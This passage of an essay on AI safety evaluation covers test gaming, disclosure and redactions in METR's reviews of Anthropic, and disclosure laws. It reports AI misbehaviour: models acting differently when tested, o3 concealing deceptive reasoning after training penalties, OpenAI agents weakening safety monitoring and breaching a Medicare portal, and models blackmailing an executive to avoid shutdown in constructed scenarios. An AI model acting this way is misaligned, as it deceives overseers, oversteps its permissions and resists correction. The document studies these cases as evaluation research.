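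Santos-Grueiro also tried to remove the clues from two small open models through training. He first gave them behaviours that depended on context, such as agreeing that the Earth is flat when the prompt described a flat-Earther, or writing insecure code when it mentioned a certain year. He then penalised the model during training whenever a second network could identify the context from the model's internal state. This suppressed the unwanted behaviours without a measurable loss of usefulness. But in the insecure-code experiments the behaviour stopped even though the second network could still identify the context, and in some runs stronger training brought a suppressed behaviour back. The method makes it harder for a model to behave differently in tests but can't guarantee that it won't.

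### Why exploratory tests suffer less

When no decision depends on a result, the developer has little to gain from selecting a version that scored well by luck or training towards the questions. An exploratory tester can also change the test after each surprising result, which makes it hard to prepare for. The national test of American pupils similarly stayed informative because teachers had little reason to coach pupils for it.

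Exploratory tests still have some consequences. Ho and Polikoff call the national test low-stakes "but not no-stakes", because states use it to compare themselves with each other. A developer who competes on a published AI benchmark has the same reasons to game it that Meta had for gaming Chatbot Arena, even if no safety policy mentions the benchmark.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, requires no incentive. Researchers publish a benchmark so that others can use it, people discuss the questions online, and developers collect those discussions when they gather training data from the internet. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the most useful benchmarks tend to leave the most traces. A model may then recall the answers, or it may learn what tests look like in general, which makes even tests whose questions never leaked less reliable.

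A model also may not be able to distinguish tests that have consequences from tests that don't. If it has learned in training to behave well whenever its input looks like a test, it will do so in exploratory tests too, and the results will mislead researchers who want to know how it normally behaves.

### Defences and what they cost

A held-out test, kept unseen and unused until a decision depends on it, protects against leaks and against training towards particular questions. But reuse weakens this protection, so someone has to keep writing and checking new questions. Holding questions back also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes in them.

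Another defence is to replace the questions regularly. Koretz argued in Education Week, also in 2008, that teachers can inflate scores only if they can predict something about the coming test. Texas published its questions after each round and wrote new ones, but the format and content barely changed, and scores still rose much faster than on the national test. Maine's 1992 and 1996 mathematics tests had no questions in common, so Lee and colleagues could not link the two directly. People who test AI models face the same choice between small changes, which leave the test predictable, and large ones, which make it unclear whether an 80% cut-off still means the same thing.

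Independent testers have less reason to want a particular score. The national test uses trained consultants instead of the pupils' own teachers. It gives each pupil only a sample of the questions, so it can cover far more material than a teacher could easily coach. But it provides no scores for individual schools and doesn't cover every subject each time. Outside testers of AI models need early access and enough time before a release, which costs the developer money and delays the product.

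Chatbot Arena was also independent of the developers, but they still chose which versions to publish. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at once. Companies would lose some useful feedback on unfinished models, but readers would know how many versions a company had tested to get its score.

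None of these measures stops a model from recognising a test. To deal with that, testers have to make tests resemble ordinary use, or compare test results with what the model does after release, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. Realistic simulations are expensive, and a comparison after release may come too late to prevent harm. Developers can also train a model to stop showing signs of deception, but this may teach it to hide the deception instead. According to Kovařík and colleagues, when OpenAI penalised its o3 model for deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to conceal the reasoning while continuing to misbehave. A developer that trains against one method of detecting deception therefore needs another that it never uses in training.

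## What should be published and what kept secret

Keeping a test's questions secret stops developers from training towards them, but it also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Secrecy is a bigger problem for exploratory evaluations, because researchers need the prompts, transcripts and failed attempts to repeat the test, vary it and find its mistakes. Readers of a decision-triggering evaluation mainly want to know whether the company kept its promise, so they need the rule, the cut-off, the result and the decision, and can usually do without the questions.

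OpenAI's report on its tacit knowledge test comes close to this, since it leaves out the questions but shows how OpenAI's treatment of refusals determined its verdict on GPT-6 Astra.

### What each use should disclose

| Item | Exploratory evaluation | Decision-triggering evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the testers wanted to learn, and how the aim changed | The capability threshold, cut-off and action, before the test |
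| Questions or tasks | All of them, unless they are dangerous | A few examples, and the rest after the test retires |
| Prompts and tools | Full text and settings | The amount of effort and general method, with details for an outside reviewer |
| Transcripts | A random sample, plus the most informative ones | Access for a reviewer |
| Scoring | Full instructions, including those for an AI grader | The treatment of refusals, broken questions and repeated runs |
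| Failed attempts | What the testers tried and why they dropped it | The number of runs and versions, with every score that counted |
| Result | Scores and surprises, with their uncertainty | Scores before and after any adjustment, with their uncertainty |
| Decision | None to report | Who decided, when, and any departure from the rule |

Random samples of transcripts matter because a developer who picks them by hand can pick reassuring ones. Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish whatever their purpose. For example, a transcript in which a model corrects a mistake in growing a virus could help an attacker as much as a researcher. Testers can still publish how many attempts they made and how the model compared with experts.

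A company can also prove that it hasn't changed a secret test by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file containing the questions, scoring rules and cut-off before running the test. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, and changing one word of the file gives a different string. Anyone who later receives the file can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one. The hash doesn't show that the questions are good or that the training team never saw them, so a reviewer still has to examine the file and how the company handled it.

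Summaries can hide simple errors. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of automated research, it found that the company had counted one missing survey response as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence that wasn't in Anthropic's report.

Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. AI companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which seldom contain enough detail for them to copy the methods. Publishing evidence also exposes evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the company, and it lets outside scientists take part, who have less to gain than company staff from faster development. Even in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which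 Cotra offers as a good example, METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

### Evaluation Cards

Most published results lack details that nobody has a reason to hide. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record to go with each result. The proposal is based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Its framework covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. Software fills in much of the record from existing databases, because developers have rarely adopted reporting schemes that require them to complete another form.

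Each card traces a score to the exact measurement behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of one version of that benchmark. The card also shows which settings needed to repeat the test are missing, where the documentation has gaps, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether different reports are comparable.

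Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Some of the missing settings may appear in original reports that the databases don't capture fully. But when developers and outsiders reported the same results, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings and developers supplied none.

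The cards suit exploratory evaluations and ordinary benchmarks better than safety decisions. Reuel and colleagues leave separate preregistration systems to record commitments made before a test, so a complete card could still omit the cut-off and the action it triggers. A developer using a card for a safety decision would need to link it to a dated record of both.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

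Companies can show a reviewer evidence that they don't want to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates that a reviewer can learn a lot this way, though the public may see little of it.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

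METR concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the pace of an earlier period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. It also published a good deal about how uncertain this conclusion was. Its main estimate was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

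Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR freely shared its broadest conclusions, but wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing secrets.

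METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. This falls short of the standard Cotra had set out in September, that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie but should be able to form their own views on difficult scientific questions.

Anthropic's public summary was also more definite than its private evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public August risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"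 would have been more informative. The difference between the two versions mattered because METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Publishing the estimate and its uncertainty would have revealed little about how to train a model.

In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, pointing out that a good reason not to publish something isn't necessarily a good reason to withhold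 it from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but its stated concern about helping competitors applies much less to a confidential copy.

### Vetoes and redactions

The terms of METR's reviews have varied. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts to compare. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 also covered the redactions made for the public version. Having a reviewer check the redactions protects readers fairly well, because the reviewer can warn them if a missing passage would change the conclusion.

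Companies had more control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* because any participant could withdraw partway through. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers weren't told about every supporting detail that companies removed.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that its models posed little danger. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, but it let METR publish it without redactions, even though the reviewers found Anthropic's evidence inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The reviewers also wrote that examples missing from the public report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

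Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside evaluators published, Reuters reported in an investigation summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Two days after that summary appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

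| METR's work | Companies' power over publication | What readers learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Withdraw, or redact non-public information about themselves | Only those METR considered highly relevant |
| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic made none |
| Research speed assessment, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
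| Work under the terms announced on 15 October 2026 | No veto, but can redact certain sensitive findings | Nothing yet |

Anthropic made many redactions to the research speed assessment but none to the misalignment review, the only one of the two it could veto. This is probably because the misalignment reviewers worked only from Anthropic's risk report, while the research speed team saw confidential data. Companies will have more to redact as evaluators see more. Removing the veto is still an improvement, because readers can see that a declared redaction has left something out, but they can't tell how many critical reviews a company has blocked.

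Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report. A useful standard would distinguish between reasons for redaction. Instructions for making a weapon should reach as few people as possible, but a regulator could read commercial secrets in confidence.

### Whether disclosure discourages looking

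Companies may investigate less if every finding can bring a penalty. They may also write less down, so that a worried engineer makes a phone call instead of leaving a record. This would damage exploratory evaluation most, because nobody requires companies to look for problems they haven't thought of yet.

Suppose a flaw would cost a company $1 million to fix, and has a 10% chance of causing harm that would cost the company $30 million. Leaving the flaw undiscovered costs $3 million on average, so a company that can search cheaply should look for it. If a regulator fines a company $5 million for every flaw the company finds, finding and fixing this one costs $6 million, and the company saves money by not looking. If the regulator instead fines companies only for hiding flaws, a company that reports and fixes the flaw still pays just $1 million. Higher liability for harm can also make searching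 worthwhile. If the harm would cost the company $100 million, an undiscovered flaw costs $10 million on average, which is more than the $6 million it costs to find and fix the flaw and pay the fine.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

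The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, began collecting confidential reports in 1975 and handed the job to NASA the following year, because people were more likely to report to an organisation that couldn't punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but this doesn't apply to accidents or crimes.

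The system protects people who report mistakes without excusing what they did, and AI regulators could copy that. But NASA receives reports from thousands of pilots, while only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Voluntary reports also can't show how often something happens, which makes them much more useful for finding hazards than for deciding whether a system is safe enough.

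In October 2026, CBS News wrote that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, in an investigation that began that summer. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Company lawyers might well respond by advising staff to write fewer frank memos about failed tests. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so a company is most at risk if its private documents contradict its public claims, and publishing a failure reduces that risk.

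OpenAI kept publishing failures during the investigation. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's count. On 20 October, ABC News reported two recent cases in which OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. This is evidence against the strongest version of the chilling argument, but outsiders don't know how many cases OpenAI kept to itself. The company was slow to tell some of the people affected. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't hear about it until September.

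Critics of voluntary disclosure reply that it protects nobody if it carries no consequences, since a company can publish 19 failures and change nothing. After the Hugging Face break-in, the chair of another UK parliamentary committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that outside audits need to come with legal liability (Axios, *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026).

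The critics are right about decisions, because a company that can ignore a cut-off without consequences hasn't committed to it. Regulators can give the critics what they want by penalising a company for hiding a known danger, skipping a promised test or releasing a model against its own rule, without punishing it for publishing alarming exploratory findings.

### What the law requires developers to reveal

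The United States has no general federal duty to disclose safety tests. President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to share results with the government, but President Trump scrapped its reporting requirements (Axios, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026).

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. After a material change to the framework, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public may learn of a looser threshold only after the company has used it. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give their results and describe the role of outside evaluators. It must also regularly summarise for the state its assessments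 of the risks from using models internally.

The law lets companies redact trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without exposing what the redactions protect, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require them to publish test questions, transcripts or the number of attempts.

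SB 53 also partly addresses the chilling argument. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The requirement doesn't apply to deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out, so researchers can look for it without having to report an incident each time they find it.

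Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The amended law is close to California's in requiring developers to publish frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

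The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to disclose more detail, but mostly to officials. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including evaluation results, the reasons they consider the risk acceptable and the safety margins they used. They must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and provide more on request. They have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

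Massachusetts legislators have considered going further. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a version of a state bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings. Anthropic endorsed that version, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker one.

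## When exploratory results are used as thresholds

In February 2026, Anthropic miscounted a response to a survey of 16 of its employees. It was using the survey to help decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its AI research threshold, which at the time meant being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Most of its automated tests of this ability had saturated, so its decision depended mainly on the survey.

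### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's most important question to employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Eleven employees chose the most reassuring option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers.

Anthropic then messaged those five directly. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them now agreed that it was unlikely. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". It reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

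METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with using the survey this way. The most serious is that the lowest option was too wide. An employee who saw a 2% chance and one who saw a 45% chance had to give the same answer. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen the lowest option. A developer who thinks a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm needs the probability of danger to be below 1%, and no set of answers to this question could have shown that. METR suggested adding an option for "very unlikely" (less than 1%) or letting people write in any percentage.

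Following up only on the worrying answers also biases the count. Suppose each person asked to reconsider has a 20% chance of switching sides. If Anthropic had followed up with all 16 employees, on average one of the five who gave worrying answers and about two of the other eleven would have switched, leaving about six worrying answers. Following up with only the five leaves four on average. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, so it considered this a minor issue, but it noted that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

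The survey's wording pointed the same way. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

A sample of 16 is also small. If 5 of 16 people give a worrying answer, the share of all staff who would do so could be from 11% to 59%, at 95% confidence. Polling more people would narrow that range, but staff opinion may still be wrong. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Answers also depend on the question. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools at work, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times.

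If Anthropic's staff overrate AI as those developers did, the survey results would tend to overstate the danger, which is the safer mistake when the aim is to rule danger out. METR was more worried about respondents' estimates of what a model could do with better tools. Some respondents may have spent little time with the model, and people can easily underestimate an ability that nobody has yet tried to bring out.

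Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had criticised an earlier version of the method when Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4.5. Under Anthropic's rule at the time, the model fell short if most respondents thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most also thought it less than tripled their productivity. Greenblatt objected that if even a quarter of staff thought it could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. With Opus 4.6, nearly a third of respondents initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", but a majority rule would still have cleared the model.

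Most of these flaws would do little harm if Anthropic had used the survey only to learn about the model.

| Feature of the survey | In exploratory work | In a rule-out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 respondents | Enough to collect examples of what the model does badly | Too few to show that worried staff are rare |
| One option for everything from 0 to 50% | Identifies the people worth interviewing | Can't show that the chance is small |
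| Follow-up with five people | Researchers learn most from the unusual answers | Answers can change in only one direction |
| A heading about missing abilities | Produces a list of abilities to test next | May lead people to understate what the model can do |
| Unclear time spent with the model | A first impression can suggest an experiment | Staff may dismiss an ability they never tried to bring out |

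METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic had privately shared further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR relied mostly on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Greenblatt had also agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.5, because he assumed the model was not a huge jump from earlier ones and because METR had measured its time horizon.

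The months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it released the model. It made the right decision, but according to METR, the evidence it used didn't establish the conclusion. The same procedure would have been just as reassuring about a model with a 40% chance of being over the threshold.

### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

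METR also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration, and this objection became more important as the year went on. Progress could become much faster even if people still chose the direction of the research, because AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results. Under Anthropic's current policy, a doubling of the pace of progress also counts as reaching the threshold, even if no model can replace the staff.

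Tests of individual models were also becoming less useful for ruling out capabilities. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but couldn't get the quick upper bound on the model's abilities that it wanted. It had to rely on weaker evidence, namely that the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and focused on poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again thought full automation unlikely, but was uncertain.

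The pace of progress is harder to measure than a model's score, because someone has to decide what to compare it with. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic's policy uses two comparisons: the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

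METR's study of research at Anthropic was the best public evidence on this question. Its main estimate was that progress had reached 1.9 times its earlier pace. Cotra (2026), who had not worked on the study, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's statements changed quickly, partly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe the risks to investors.

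| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI is speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's share filing, first amendment | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR, reviewing the August report | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
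| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's share filing, second amendment | The company has met it, based on what it expects from future models |

The last two positions are compatible, since the system card covers one model and the filing covers the company's overall rate of progress. The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. Zinner points out that this makes sense because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, and a company that waits for the scores may act too late. But a forecast is harder to check than an observed result, and Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

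The disagreement about July is narrower, because most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

### Why METR's study couldn't settle the question

METR's staff followed the evidence, interviewed researchers and judged which measurements were informative, rather than setting out to apply a fixed rule. This is a good way to investigate something nobody understands well, but it leaves many reasonable choices open, and in this case the verdict depended on which choices the staff made.

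The estimate depends partly on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Only the first would mean that the acceleration was partly an illusion.

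Another choice is how to model the difficulty of benchmark tasks. Different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it doesn't reflect these choices.

If the months before October 2025 were unusually slow for Anthropic, the later increase looks larger than it should. The policy's baseline is the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much. The study's benchmark scores also cover well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

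Even without these problems, the estimate would be too close to 2 to show whether the true figure is above it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, METR's interval implies a chance of roughly 37% to 56% that the true figure is above 2, depending on where the curve is centred. Distinguishing 1.9 from 2 would take nearly 40 times as much data of the same kind, and no company produces that many models.

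Cotra tried to check the doubling by estimating how much faster Anthropic's researchers would need to be. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Cotra estimates that efficiency research would have to go 2 to 3 times faster. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally, so the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, and tripling that speed takes nine times the labour. Because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she settles on about 10 times the labour, a figure she considers very uncertain.

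In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. The match only weakly supports a doubling, because the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true pace was 1.3 times or 3 times the old one. With Anthropic's example and Cotra's assumption about labour, a pace of 1.3 would require 2.6 times the labour and a pace of 3 would require 25 times. The polls are also poor evidence, because staff voted with emoji reactions and described their own work, not the company's progress.

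METR's process was flexible in ways that would cause problems in a formal test. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Researchers can work around a missing measurement and report that it is missing, but if a rule had depended on this one, Anthropic could have avoided a verdict by withholding the data.

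The study was very valuable as exploration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A study that moves well-informed people from an estimate of 1.2 to one near 2 has taught them a lot, even if it can't establish whether the true value is above or below 2. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), gives only one figure in its opening, "around twice as quickly", which is also the threshold.

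The best available evidence can therefore be a poor basis for a yes-or-no verdict. A decision-maker could still use it to answer a different question, such as whether Anthropic could confidently rule out a doubling. By November it clearly could not. Anthropic's determination was consistent with this, but the company said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications", so investors learned that it had met the threshold before they learned what would change.

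### Biology's "zone of ambiguity"

Biology tests led to a similar problem for a different reason. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around some thresholds. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high either.

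This happens because quick tests measure something that a dangerous model needs but a harmless one may also have. Suppose a developer estimates a 30% chance that a model could really help a novice make a weapon. Suppose also that a model with this ability would pass a knowledge test 99% of the time, and a model without it would pass 90% of the time, since it may know the facts without being able to guide someone through the laboratory work. Failing the test would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 4%, but passing would raise it only to 32%.

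While models were weak, quick tests were useful for screening. A failure ruled out danger with little effort, and a pass gave the developer a reason to investigate further. Once every new model passes, the test no longer helps anyone decide. Developers who treat each pass as proof of danger and critics who dismiss the danger because the test is only a quiz both treat an exploratory result as conclusive.

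Laboratory trials with novices are more direct. Anthropic said it had helped run an extensive one, but that the results remained ambiguous. It also said such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial published in February 2026 by the research organisation Active Site, illustrates both difficulties. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the core steps of the whole process.

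Only four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of 76 in the other group (6.6%), so the difference means very little. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though a gap this large could easily arise by chance. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

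That interval includes both AI slightly hindering novices and AI more than doubling their success rate. If a company had promised to add safeguards once AI doubled novices' success rate, it couldn't have used this trial to decide whether to add them. The trial does suggest that mid-2025 models fell well short of making complex laboratory work easy for beginners, which the quick tests couldn't show. But developers had released several more capable models by the time the results came out, and an upper limit for an old model doesn't apply to a stronger one.

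The trial also recorded details that a single completion rate leaves out, such as how far people got. People in the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, even when they didn't finish. Researchers running exploratory evaluations can use this data to find out where novices get stuck and whether newer models help at that point. A follow-up on one difficult step could be much shorter than the original trial, though it would measure less of the threat.

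Developers have to make decisions even when they are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a model without establishing that the model needed them. By September 2026, it was making firmer judgements. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

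When results are ambiguous, a company can sensibly protect the model as if it were dangerous and keep studying whether it is, provided the safeguards are practical. This is harder at a threshold where the required safeguards don't yet exist, because caution would then mean stopping work, perhaps for years, based on evidence that could point either way.

### Blackmail rates from constructed scenarios

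Propensity tests raise a different problem, because their results are percentages that look like forecasts. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues), which tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios set at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model told to promote American industrial competitiveness handles a company's email and reads that an executive plans to shut it down at five that afternoon. Other emails show that the executive is having an affair, but nobody suggests that the model should use this information.

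The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the setting, so the researchers adapted it, and o3 then used blackmail in 9% of runs.

Many headlines led with the 96%. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 90% to 99%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But the precision applies only to more runs of the same scenario. To forecast how often a model will blackmail people in ordinary use, someone would also need to know how often it will face a situation like this one:

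rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model responds with blackmail

Suppose an agent does a million tasks a day and attempts blackmail 96% of the time when it is in such a situation. If the situation arises once in a million tasks, the agent will attempt blackmail about once a day. If it arises once in a billion tasks, the agent will attempt blackmail about once every three years. The experiment measured the blackmail rate to within a few percentage points but provided no information about how often the situation arises, and an estimate of that could be off by a factor of a thousand.

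Lynch and colleagues stated these limits clearly. They had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. They had deliberately closed off the model's other options so that it had to choose between failing at its goal and doing harm, and real situations usually offer more alternatives. They had also put a lot of important information close together, which may have led the model to treat the affair as a clue it was supposed to use.

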